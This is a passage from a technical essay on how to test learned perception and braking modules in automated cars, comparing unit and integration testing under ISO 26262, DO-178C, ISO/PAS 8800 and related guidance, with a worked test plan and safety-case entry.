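Even after engineers find the faulty part, they may not be able to repair it without affecting the rest. Suppose a detector always reports pedestrians as 1 m closer than they are, and the car must start braking 15 m away. A head trained with this detector learns to brake at a reported distance of 14 m, and the car stops in time. If engineers then correct the detector but don't retrain the head, the car starts braking 1 m too late.

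Engineers then retrain the detector and remove its error. The new detector is more accurate by any test, but the head still brakes at a reported distance of 14 m, which is now the true distance. The car starts braking 1 m too late because the head still compensates for an error that the detector no longer makes.

Kapse lists easy replacement of modules as an advantage of modular systems, but the example shows that easy replacement requires more than a matching format. Later modules must also not depend on the old module's particular errors. If the head takes distance as its input, engineers can test for that dependence by giving the head exact distances.

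With a learned array, engineers cannot type in an exact input to check for this. If the steering and sign-reading heads share the encoder, the team must also retest all three heads after repairing the encoder, and perhaps retrain them. A repair to the braking head alone takes much less work to check.

### What testers say they do

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test automated driving systems or research such testing. Of these, 59 per cent worked at research institutes. The team sent 5,200 emails, largely to addresses found on the programming site GitHub, and selected 90 complete responses from the 206 it received. The other ten participants came from a pilot group. The results are therefore a rough guide to practice, especially in companies.

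Eighty of the respondents worked on systems with several modules. Of these, 39 tested only modules, 21 tested both modules and complete systems, and the other 20 apparently tested only complete systems. So almost half did not report testing complete systems, although some may have had colleagues who did. Among those who tested modules, 70 per cent tested perception, 65 per cent planning and 27 per cent control.

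Of all the survey respondents, 74 per cent used online tests and 55 per cent used offline ones, with many using both. Offline testing was more common among industry practitioners than among researchers. About 53 per cent of the practitioners focused on real-world tests, while 62 per cent of the researchers used simulators.

Only 20 respondents worked on end-to-end systems, and three-quarters of those were at research institutes. Of the 20, 65 per cent treated the network as a black box, checking its outputs without examining its interior, and 50 per cent used some internal information. Liao and colleagues suggest that this second group may include people who inspect the arrays at intermediate layers during a simulation. That would still be an integrated test, since the real encoder produces the arrays, but testers would observe it at an extra point. None of the 20 reported tests that used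 full access to the network's interior.

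## What safety standards say about unit and integration tests

More than half of the testers in that survey worked at research institutes, which can usually choose their own test levels. A supplier of braking software has less freedom, because its customer or an authority is likely to ask for evidence that it followed a safety standard. Before the supplier skips the braking head's unit test and tests the head only with the encoder, it has to check whether the standard allows this.

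In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which a developer must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Technical reports and "informative" annexes contain only guidance.

### Unit tests in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires developers to test each software unit and show, among other things, that it meets its specification, does nothing unintended and has enough computing resources. The standard lists five test methods and recommends each more or less strongly, depending on the risk the function carries. Salay and Czarnecki judged how far the methods in the 2011 edition apply to a learned component:

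| Method | What the tester does | Does it apply to a learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | Compares the unit's output with its specification | Only as far as a partial specification exists |
| Interface test | Checks the values that enter and leave the unit | Yes |
| Fault injection test | Introduces faults and observes the response | Yes, in a form that suits the type of model, such as changing a network's weights at random |
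| Resource usage test | Measures computing time, memory and similar quantities | Yes |
| Back-to-back comparison | Runs a design model and the code based on it on the same inputs | No |

The "model" in the last row is a design that engineers draw up before writing the code, and a trained network has no such design. But developers can use the same technique to compare two versions of a network. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) recommends a back-to-back comparison of the network in its development environment and on its target hardware, so the "no" may be too strict.

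The standard also treats failed tests more severely than machine-learning practice does. Suppose the braking head gives the wrong answer for 20 of 50,000 labelled arrays, an error rate of 0.04 per cent that would please many developers. As Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262, each of the 20 is a serious failure that somebody has to assess, because developers can eliminate every software error on a known input. They would add a requirement to find out why each test passed or failed. For example, a head might brake for all the recorded pedestrians only because they were at marked crossings, and then fail to brake for one who steps out between parked cars.

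If engineers don't run a unit test in the target environment, they have to analyse how the test environment differs from it and specify additional tests in the target environment for later phases. This rule mentions source code and object code, so it probably mainly concerns processors and compilers. If it were applied to the braking head, a supplier who tested with arrays from encoder version 7.2 would have to list the differences from version 7.3 and plan a test with the newer encoder. On this reading, the standard allows an imperfect unit test as long as an integration test makes up for its weaknesses.

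The 2018 edition, which replaced the one Salay and Czarnecki assessed, combines tests with reviews and code analysis in a single clause on "software unit verification". It keeps the five test methods but loosens the rule on the test environment, which now has to suit the objectives of the test, considering the target, instead of matching the target as closely as possible. Developers still have to analyse the differences between the test environment and the target and add later tests. Neither edition has special rules for neural networks or for inputs that another network has learned.

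The 2011 edition lists the same five methods for integration tests, but the tester compares unit test results with the unit's design and integration test results with the architecture. To claim compliance with ISO 26262, a developer must meet every requirement, including the comparison with the unit's design, unless the safety plan shows that the requirement does not apply or an assessed rationale explains why not meeting it is acceptable. The supplier could therefore propose testing the head only with the encoder, but would have to justify this. It would be hard to argue that realistic arrays were unavailable if the customer could have recorded some.

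The supplier also has to decide which version it is testing. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies the standard to LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. LaneNet's developers must freeze the trained network before unit testing so that the weights stay the same throughout the tests. Freezing the complete network fixes both the encoder and the head. If a supplier freezes only the braking head, the customer can still retrain the encoder, which can change what the head's input means.

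### The DO-178C rule on repeated tests

DO-178C, the main software standard for civil aircraft, more explicitly allows developers to skip a low-level test if an integration test already provides the required coverage of the requirements and the code. Low-level tests check code against detailed design requirements, and the standard distinguishes them from tests of integrated software and of software on its target hardware. Its guidance is more cautious about using low-level tests in place of high-level ones, because low-level tests exercise less of the software's overall functionality and so may be less effective than nominally equivalent high-level tests.

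MathWorks' *Qualified Test Generation* describes how a developer can use this rule. The developer runs the high-level tests first, measures which low-level requirements they cover, and generates new tests only for the rest. If a program has 40 low-level requirements and the high-level tests cover 34, the developer needs low-level tests for the other six.

The required code coverage depends on how serious a failure would be, on a scale on which level A is the most critical:

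| Coverage | What the tests must do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every statement at least once | A, B and C |
| Decision | Make every decision come out both true and false | A and B |
| Modified condition/decision | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | A |

The hand-written braking function has one decision with two conditions: the object is a pedestrian, and the time to impact is below 3 seconds. Three scenes are enough for all three kinds of coverage. The function should brake for a pedestrian 12 m away and closing at 5 m/s. It should not brake for a cyclist at the same distance and speed, or for a pedestrian 20 m away and 4 seconds from impact. If an integration test with the real detector includes these scenes, the developer does not need low-level tests to cover the code.

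None of the three scenes has a closing speed of zero, so the tests would not reveal the division by zero. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs, which are easiest to write for the function alone. Developers often need unit tests to reach full code coverage, because some code runs only in conditions that are hard to produce in the complete system.

Code coverage is easy to achieve for the braking head. Passing one image through the encoder and head may run every statement, even if all the weights are wrong.

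The other half of the condition, coverage of the low-level requirements, is much harder to apply. An integration test can count towards a requirement written for the braking function, such as "brake if the time to impact is below 3 seconds", but nobody wrote such requirements for the individual weights or for the million numbers in the array. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard for machine learning, identifies this as a gap in current certification, because the low-level design that training produces cannot be traced directly to what the function is supposed to do. The DO-178C rule therefore supports testing ordinary software after integration, but it does not settle how to test what a network has learned.

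EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, allows developers to show compliance by following the standard or by proposing another method. The alternative must provide an equivalent level of software safety, and the agency must approve it.

### Aviation guidance for learned models

EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, worked on a W-shaped development process, which adds a second V for learning. Engineers first check the trained model against data. They then convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft and check it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour. Tests against the larger system's requirements come after that. The process therefore verifies the model separately from integration, but that model can be a complete network that takes in camera images.

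ARP6983/ED-324 introduces a larger unit, the machine learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models, with the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A developer could declare an encoder and a head to be one constituent and provide evidence for the pair. This is probably the closest aviation guidance comes to accepting the two networks as a single unit. The definition does not specify how thoroughly the developer has to examine the interface between them.

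The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before use, and only software up to level C, so developers could not use it for functions whose failure would have hazardous or catastrophic effects. It was still a draft in August 2025, when its committees were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. They planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, gives June 2027 as the target for a report with supporting information.

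### The "stand-alone" condition in ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a specification for carmakers that adapts ISO 26262 and a related standard on the limits of correctly working systems. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to test the integrated AI system and the AI components "that can be tested stand-alone". Developers must also specify the steps for joining components, then check at each level that the result conforms to the architecture and meets the safety requirements.

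The condition seems to allow a developer to omit the unit test of a component that cannot be tested by itself, but it leaves the meaning of "can" unclear. The braking head can run alone in the sense that it accepts any array of the right size. A supplier with labelled recordings from the encoder can also test what the head has learned, so the requirement for a stand-alone test would apply. A supplier without them has a better case for relying on the integrated test, at least for the head's braking decisions, but could still test the head's speed and memory use. Both suppliers must run the integrated test, and unit tests cannot replace it.

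Invented arrays are harder to justify under another requirement, that a component's test cases must adequately verify its safety requirements within the specified input space of the whole AI system. For the encoder and head together, that space consists of camera images. A tester can show which part of the space an array covers, such as pedestrians in rain at night, if the array was recorded with its photograph, but not if it was made up. The specification does not appear to have been written for this case, since none of the testing requirements in Hawkins's list mentions inputs learned by another network.

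ISO/PAS 8800 addresses whether a deep network is one unit or several, which the Swedish workshops left open. Its Annex F covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. The annex is informative, so a developer can divide a network differently and still claim conformity. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 also listed "interpretable latent features" as an example of a safety measure in training, again in an informative annex. Such features would make a learned array easier to read, but developers can leave them out.

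### A stop-sign detector tested by itself

Hawkins's stop-sign detector shows how a stand-alone test works when the input is an image. The developers started with about 52,000 photographs of traffic signs from German roads and removed those showing signs not used in Britain, where the car was to drive. They set aside a fifth of the images in each category for internal tests. The detector's initial weights came from a network that had already worked in an autonomous truck.

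The developers had to turn the safety requirements into something they could measure on photographs. The detector had to find stop signs, avoid reporting signs that were not there, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. They combined these requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score falls when the detector misses signs, reports false ones or draws boxes in the wrong place. A combined score may not show which kind of error is common, so they also had to justify that 0.90 was high enough to satisfy all three requirements.

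People who had not helped to develop the detector prepared a separate set of images for the final test. They included difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and made some of these by altering real photographs. The chosen detector scored at least 0.90 until the artificial haze reached 0.5 on the scale used.

These are clear unit tests because the testers knew what each picture showed and could add fog to a photograph without running another network. Even the joint inside the detection function is readable, because the first stage draws boxes and the second classifies the part of the image inside each box. The results go into a database of objects that the decision software uses. The example does not include a joint like the one between the braking encoder and head.

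It also stops before the integration tests, although the detector's requirements depend on the software that uses its reports. On the most natural reading, the detector is allowed to report a non-existent stop sign in up to 1 per cent of frames. At 10 frames a second, that could be one false report every 10 seconds. This is acceptable only if the decision software waits for several reports before it brakes. Waiting may still fail if the detector reports an advertising board as a stop sign for dozens of frames in a row. A test on separate photographs can't show whether the decision software would handle such a run of false reports, so even this easily isolated component needs an integrated test.

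Practice has also moved away from ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki read it, by accepting some rate of error. A detector that misses a stop sign in 5 per cent of frames can now meet its requirement, but under their reading each miss would need an assessment. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise equate the safety of a learned model with its performance at set thresholds. A supplier and customer who use such thresholds must agree on them before testing, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires every component test case to have pass and fail criteria.

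### General guidance on testing AI

Documents that cover all kinds of AI mostly keep the usual test levels. Under the 2020 ISO/IEC guidelines, unit, integration and system tests can also be used for software with AI components, but the guidelines give no specific instructions for carrying out these tests, according to Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*.

The newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 appeared in 2025. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, lists component, integration and system tests, and separate tests of data and models. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Testing of AI. Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), the specification contains both requirements and guidance, and testers choose their methods based on the system's risks. A supplier could use that principle to argue for putting more effort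 into integration tests if the connection between encoder and head is the greatest risk. The catalogue descriptions do not mention inputs learned by another network.

The 2026 edition of ISTQB's AI testing syllabus classifies tests of a model service's programming interface as component integration tests. The syllabus is training material for testers, and an assessor would not accept it in place of a safety standard's requirements.

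ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, goes into more detail. It assesses whether each method in IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, applies to AI. One table covers both module testing and integration. Nine of its ten techniques, including interface and performance tests, apply to AI, and only formal verification is largely infeasible for a whole system. Because the table combines the two levels, it doesn't show whether an integration test can replace a module test. It also has no entry for a module whose input comes from another network.

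An earlier review, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), similarly found that the main testing activities in IEC 61508 were still valid for neural networks, but that most of them needed new techniques. For module testing and integration, it found no comprehensive criteria for deciding when a network had been tested enough.

The technical report also explains why it is difficult to test one safety measure at a time in a neural network. In ordinary software, engineers usually design measures against different risks to work independently, so they can test each one separately. But adding training images of pedestrians in dark coats to a network may also change how it responds to rain.

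The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, a type of document that can contain requirements. In June 2026, Ansys still described it as upcoming.

TR 5469's most useful guidance for the braking supplier concerns updates. It treats the IEC 61508 measures for modified software as applicable to AI. These include rechecking the changed module and any other modules the change affects. If the customer retrains the encoder, the head is an affected module, even though its own code and weights have not changed. Depending on the size of the change, the customer may also have to revalidate the complete system.

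## Choosing the test level

The standards allow the braking supplier to rely on integrated tests if it can justify doing so. The right level depends on the property being tested as well as the network, so a single head usually needs tests at both levels.

### Conditions for each level

A team can settle most cases by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the property depend on realistic input? Speed, memory use and output range do not, so the team should test them on the head alone.
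2. Can a person write a valid input and know the right answer? If the head takes in a distance and a speed, a unit test can cover combinations that traffic rarely produces, and it should come before integration. If the head takes in the encoder's array, a test of its braking decisions needs the encoder's output.
3. Can the team get the encoder that will be in the car? If not, it has to use recorded arrays and test again when the encoder arrives.
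4. How much does the encoder cost to run, and how often does it change? If it takes 10 milliseconds per image and changes every month, the team should test the joined networks. If it is slow and never changes, the team can save its arrays once and replay them for every new version of the head.

A cheap encoder is no reason to drop the unit test of a head whose input people can write.

Joint training gives more reason to test the networks together, because the head learns to compensate for its own encoder's errors, as with the detector that reported pedestrians 1 m too close.

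Even when all four answers favour integration, a tester sometimes has to control the head's input directly. If the encoder loses a pedestrian for half a second once in 100,000 km, the tester can't afford enough drives to see how the car responds. The tester has to cause the error on purpose, preferably by changing what the real encoder passes to the head.

### A head and an encoder from different suppliers

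The conditions for choosing a test level conflict when a carmaker buys the head from one company and the encoder from another. Nobody can write the head's input array by hand, which is a reason to test the head together with an encoder. But the head's supplier may have only the encoder it used in training, and tests with that encoder may be poor evidence of how the head will work with the one in the car.

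In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder of a simulated car but kept its driving policy fixed. The new encoder had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. It was about as good as the old one. When each encoder used its own decoder to draw an overhead map, the maps scored 0.586 and 0.593 for overlap with the true map, where 1 is perfect. But with the new encoder, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. The encoder and the policy would probably both have passed separate tests, and only a test of the two together would have shown that they did not work together.

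The researchers then put a small adapter between the two. A linear adapter, fitted to 2,048 pairs of arrays that the encoders produced from the same scenes, raised the score to 96.00. A convolutional adapter, trained on labelled scenes, raised it to 98.51. In a harder case, where the new encoder also used a different set of cameras, the score was 15.31 without an adapter, 43.79 with the linear one and 91.19 with the convolutional one. Training the convolutional adapter took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining the policy.

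A carmaker might therefore use an adapter to make a purchased encoder and head work together in about an hour, but the adapter is a third learned component that nobody has tested. Li and colleagues measured driving on only one kind of route, a right turn into dense traffic. With the new cameras, the car still scored 7 points less than before. The carmaker has to test the encoder, adapter and head together, whatever the suppliers have already shown.

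The purchase contract can make this easier by requiring the head's supplier to deliver a few thousand photographs, along with the arrays its own encoder produced from them. The carmaker would then run the new encoder on the same photographs and fit an adapter to the resulting pairs of arrays.

Researchers face the same problem when cars from different manufacturers share learned features. *CoDS* (2025) lists three remedies: retraining the encoders, building a special module to combine their features, and adding adapters. It warns that forcing features into another format can lose information. *INTACT* (2026) distinguishes adapters for particular pairs from a common format that every car translates its features into. Five encoders and four heads would need 5 × 4 = 20 adapters if every pair had its own, but 5 + 4 = 9 with a common format. A common format would also give suppliers something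 stable to test against, although people still couldn't read its arrays.

### A test plan for the braking head

Suppose the carmaker has both networks, the encoder takes 10 milliseconds per image, and the team retrains it every month. The limits in this plan are illustrative:

| Purpose | Level | Source of input | Pass criterion | After the encoder is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array size and output range | Unit | Random arrays | Every score is between 0 and 1 | Repeat only if the array's format changes |
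| Speed and memory | Unit | Random arrays | At most 5 ms and 200 MB on the car's computer | Repeat only if the array's format changes |
| 8-bit version matches 32-bit version | Unit | 10,000 recorded arrays | Scores differ by at most 0.02 | Record new arrays and repeat |
| Brakes for a pedestrian less than 12 m away | Integration | Photographs of 30,000 different scenes | No missed pedestrian | Repeat in full |
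| Does not brake without reason | Integration | Camera images from 100 hours of driving without hazards | No decision to brake | Repeat in full |
| Rare scenes | Integration | Images found by a search | No missed pedestrian in a valid image | Search again, because the weak points may have moved |
| Information lost at the boundary | Closed loop | Real arrays, with one frame replaced | The car stops in time | Produce new replacement arrays and repeat |
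| Series of decisions | Closed loop | 500 simulated drives | No collision | Repeat in full |
| Comparison with the encoder in service | Integration and closed loop | All the scenes above | No new missed pedestrian or collision | Run for every new encoder |

The 30,000 photographs take 5 minutes to process. The 100 hours of driving, at 10 frames a second, contain 3.6 million images and take 10 hours to process. The simulated drives would take 250 hours at half an hour each, as in the 2021 steering study, unless several computers shared them. The team can therefore test every trial version on the photographs and keep the simulated drives for versions that pass.

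The plan has no unit test of the head's braking decisions, so the team has to observe the head inside the joined system, inject faults into its input, look for rare scenes, and compare successive encoders.

### Reading the head's output in the joined system

The rest of the car can mask a wrong decision, so the team should record the head's score for every image, not just whether the car crashed.

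If the interfaces are readable, a tester can check the other modules too. Wang and colleagues used MoDitector to check whether a planner's path hit any object that the earlier modules had reported. A planner that steers into a pedestrian is at fault if those modules reported the pedestrian, but may not be if they didn't. The tool checked the control module by comparing the car's movement with the planned path.

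The tester cannot tell from the braking head's input what information the encoder passed on, so the tester can compare the head's score only with the right decision for the scene. If the score is wrong, the tester may be able to find out why with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact, such as another vehicle's position, from a network's internal arrays.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict where a nearby vehicle would be 1 to 4 seconds later, on a grid of cells 12.5 m wide. They also trained probes on the raw input to see how much the network's processing had added. Before collisions, the signal for the nearby vehicle usually became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Crash records alone would have shown that the car reacted too late, but not that the information was weak inside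 the network until then.

### Injecting faults at a learned boundary

A tester can write a fault directly into a readable interface. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) did this with the reported distance to the vehicle ahead and the curve of the lane. Each fault had a target variable, a size, a trigger condition and a duration. The experiment took 360 simulations, with ten repetitions for each combination of three fault types, two starting positions and six driving scenarios.

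The braking array has no element for distance, so the simplest option is to damage its numbers without knowing what they mean. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) presents a tool that adds noise to a network's internal values, limits their range or sets some of them to zero, with adjustable severity. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) set all the overhead-view features entering a planner to zero, which cut the driving score from 95.30 to 51.66. Hiding random parts of the features instead made the car more likely to hit obstacles, run red lights and leave the road.

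These results show that the planner needs the features, but a real encoder is unlikely to lose all of them at once. Hiding features can even improve driving. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, restricting the planner to selected parts of the overhead grid improved closed-loop driving, including when the restriction applied only during the test. A tester therefore can't judge from a change in the driving score whether the fault was realistic.

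Jeon and colleagues used their probes to inject a more specific fault. A probe's weights form a direction in the space of arrays. If z is the array, w the weights and w·z the probe's reading, the tester replaces z with

z′ = z + αw.

If w has length 1, setting α = 0.7 raises a reading of 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers used such changes to make the network predict that another vehicle would enter the car's path, or to correct a wrong prediction. They then used another probe to read the car's planned path from a later layer. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a policy that imitated human drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a model that predicts traffic.

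This is good evidence that a tester can inject a meaningful fault into a learned representation, but the method would be harder to use on the braking head. The networks that Jeon and colleagues studied received a list of vehicles and kept a separate array of 128 numbers for each, while the braking encoder mixes everything in the image. The changed arrays may also be unlike those the network normally produces. A probe supplied the planned path, so the experiment did not show that a car would have driven differently.

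A tester can avoid off-distribution arrays by replacing one array the encoder produced with another. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an experiment that imitated missed detections by recording a learned driving system's actions on a clear road and replaying them where there were obstacles. A tester could do the same with arrays at the braking boundary. The simulator renders each moment twice, with and without the pedestrian, and the encoder processes both images. For one or more frames, the head receives the array from the scene without the pedestrian, to simulate a missed detection.

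The tester can then measure how long the car can fail to detect a pedestrian and still stop in time. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it would normally start braking 12 m from the pedestrian, it has 2 m to spare, which it covers in 0.2 seconds. At 10 frames a second, two missed frames use up that margin, so the plan requires the car to stop in time after one missed frame.

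If the car hits the pedestrian, the head may be at fault, or the scene may have been too difficult. *Alpha* (2026) separates these causes for a simulated robot arm. It injects faults at four boundaries and runs a language-model planner and a scripted planner through 75 episodes each, with matching random seeds and starting positions. The braking team could repeat each drive with a simple rule that brakes based on the pedestrian's true distance. If that car also crashes, the original crash is not evidence against the head.

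Boundary faults can also reveal that a network relies on the wrong information. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) measured how much a planner's path changed when the researchers removed each road user from its internal processing. Removing the 150 they had flagged as misleading influences changed the path by an average of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 that really mattered. Removing another 3,151 in the background had almost no effect. An ordinary drive might not reveal this reliance as long as the misleading road users happened to lead the planner to the right path.

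No team can inject every possible fault. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, sampled 385 of 204,000 possible faults for each of several fault patterns. That is enough to estimate a failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, since 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384. Those faults were in a network's weights, but the same calculation applies to faults in an array. A sample this size can show which kinds of fault do the most harm, but it is too small to show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 cases.

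### Finding scenes that produce rare arrays

When the encoder and head are joined, a tester who wants to give the head a rare array has to find an image that makes the encoder produce it.

A written requirement is a good place to start. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (*RBT4DNN*, 2025) used the rule that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 m ahead in the same lane. They labelled training images with terms such as "same lane", then fine-tuned an image generator on the images that met the rule's condition. A program checked whether the driving network accelerated when given new images from the generator. Without fine-tuning, the generator drew cars driving the wrong way and changed the camera's viewpoint.

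The rule was deliberately weaker than the traffic law behind it. The law requires more than 10 m between cars, so any acceleration at that distance is clearly wrong. For the braking head, a team could generate images of pedestrians in full view within 8 m, although the requirement applies up to 12 m, so that an error of a metre or two in the generated distance would not change the right answer. People would still have to check that the images were valid.

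Generated images cover the conditions that somebody has thought to write down, but a search can find others. MoDitector scores a scene higher when the chosen module's error is larger, the other modules' average error is smaller, and the car comes closer to another object. It makes small changes to high-scoring scenes and larger changes to the rest.

The braking encoder has no error that such a score could use, but a probe for pedestrians could partly substitute for one. The search would look for images in which the probe detects a pedestrian but the head's score is low. These images are the best candidates for a fault in the head, because the array still contains information about the pedestrian. Engineers would still have to investigate each case, because the head may be unable to use that information in the form the probe reads.

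### Comparing the old and new encoder

After retraining, a better total can hide new failures. Suppose the team runs the head with the old and new encoders on the same 10,000 scenes:

| | New encoder: right decision | New encoder: wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder: right decision | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old encoder: wrong decision | 70 | 30 |

The number of right decisions rises from 9,900 to 9,940, but the car now makes the wrong decision in 30 scenes it used to get right. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips can disrupt later processing even when average performance improves. Under the braking plan, one newly missed pedestrian among the 30 scenes is enough to stop the release.

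In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) measured negative flips in text search by replacing an older search program with each of three newer ones and testing them on three collections of questions. In one case, the new program found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 2,959 questions, up from 1,600, but failed on 63 that the old one had handled. Across the nine combinations of program and collection, the newer programs lost between 1.9 and 12.4 per cent of the earlier successes. Some of these losses also led to wrong answers from an unchanged language model. That model received ordinary text, whose meaning does not depend on which program finds it, so a braking head that receives unfamiliar arrays could do much worse.

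The team should rerun every scene instead of trying to predict which ones will fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicted regressions across updates of language models. Rerunning 10,000 photographs through this encoder takes less than two minutes.

Photographs alone are not enough for the comparison, though. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners on new recordings and compared them with the versions they treated as already in service. One of the planners, PlanTF, had a lower offline error in 6 of 12 runs but worse closed-loop scores in all 12. In one run, the updated planner failed 19 of the 32 scenarios that the original had passed, and passed only 4 that the original had failed. Both planners received lists of objects, so the experiment is evidence about updates in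 general, not about encoders.

The choice of reference version also mattered. A common measure of forgetting compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group of scenes. For PlanTF, this measure detected no loss, because on average the damage had already happened by the time the model had learned each group. The braking team should therefore compare each candidate with the encoder in customers' cars, not only with last month's trial version. *ContinualDrive* also allows a third verdict, besides better and worse, for differences too small to detect. A release rule should specify in advance what happens in that case.

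The comparison is still necessary after retraining the head with the new encoder. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that a more accurate upstream model can make the downstream model worse, even after the downstream model is retrained on the new outputs. For example, separating the cases with the better outputs may require a curved boundary when the downstream model can only draw a straight line.

### The written justification

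A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the team leaves out the unit test of the braking decision, the safety case has to explain why. With invented version numbers and results, the entry might read:

| Part | Entry for encoder 7.3 with head 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Tests of the joined networks give enough evidence about the head's braking decisions without a separate unit test of those decisions. |
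| Reason | Nobody can write a valid array or check one by eye. The real encoder is available, takes 10 ms per image and changes every month. |
| Evidence | The head missed no pedestrian in 30,000 scenes. It missed none that it had detected with encoder 7.2. The car stopped in time in all 385 drives with one lost frame. All unit tests of size, speed and number format passed. |
| Remaining risk | The scenes may not represent every road where the car will drive. The head may fail on an array that none of them produced. The simulator may make braking look easier than it is. |

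An assessor should reject impossibility as the only reason for skipping a unit test, because the team could record arrays and replay them. The stronger reason is that replay would give the same braking decisions as the joined networks, but the team would have to record the arrays again each month.

The test also has to be large enough to support the claim. The 30,000 scenes support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but only for scenes like those in the test. The 385 drives without a crash show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the crash rate after a lost frame is below about 0.8 per cent. If the safety case requires a lower rate, the team has to run more drives or add another protection, such as a separate emergency-braking function with its own sensor.

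Each remaining risk needs a response. For unfamiliar arrays, the team could install a monitor that reports when the encoder's output leaves the range seen in testing, and add the reported scenes to the next test set. The entry applies only to this encoder and this head, so when the carmaker installs encoder 7.4, the team has to repeat the tests marked in the plan and rewrite the entry.
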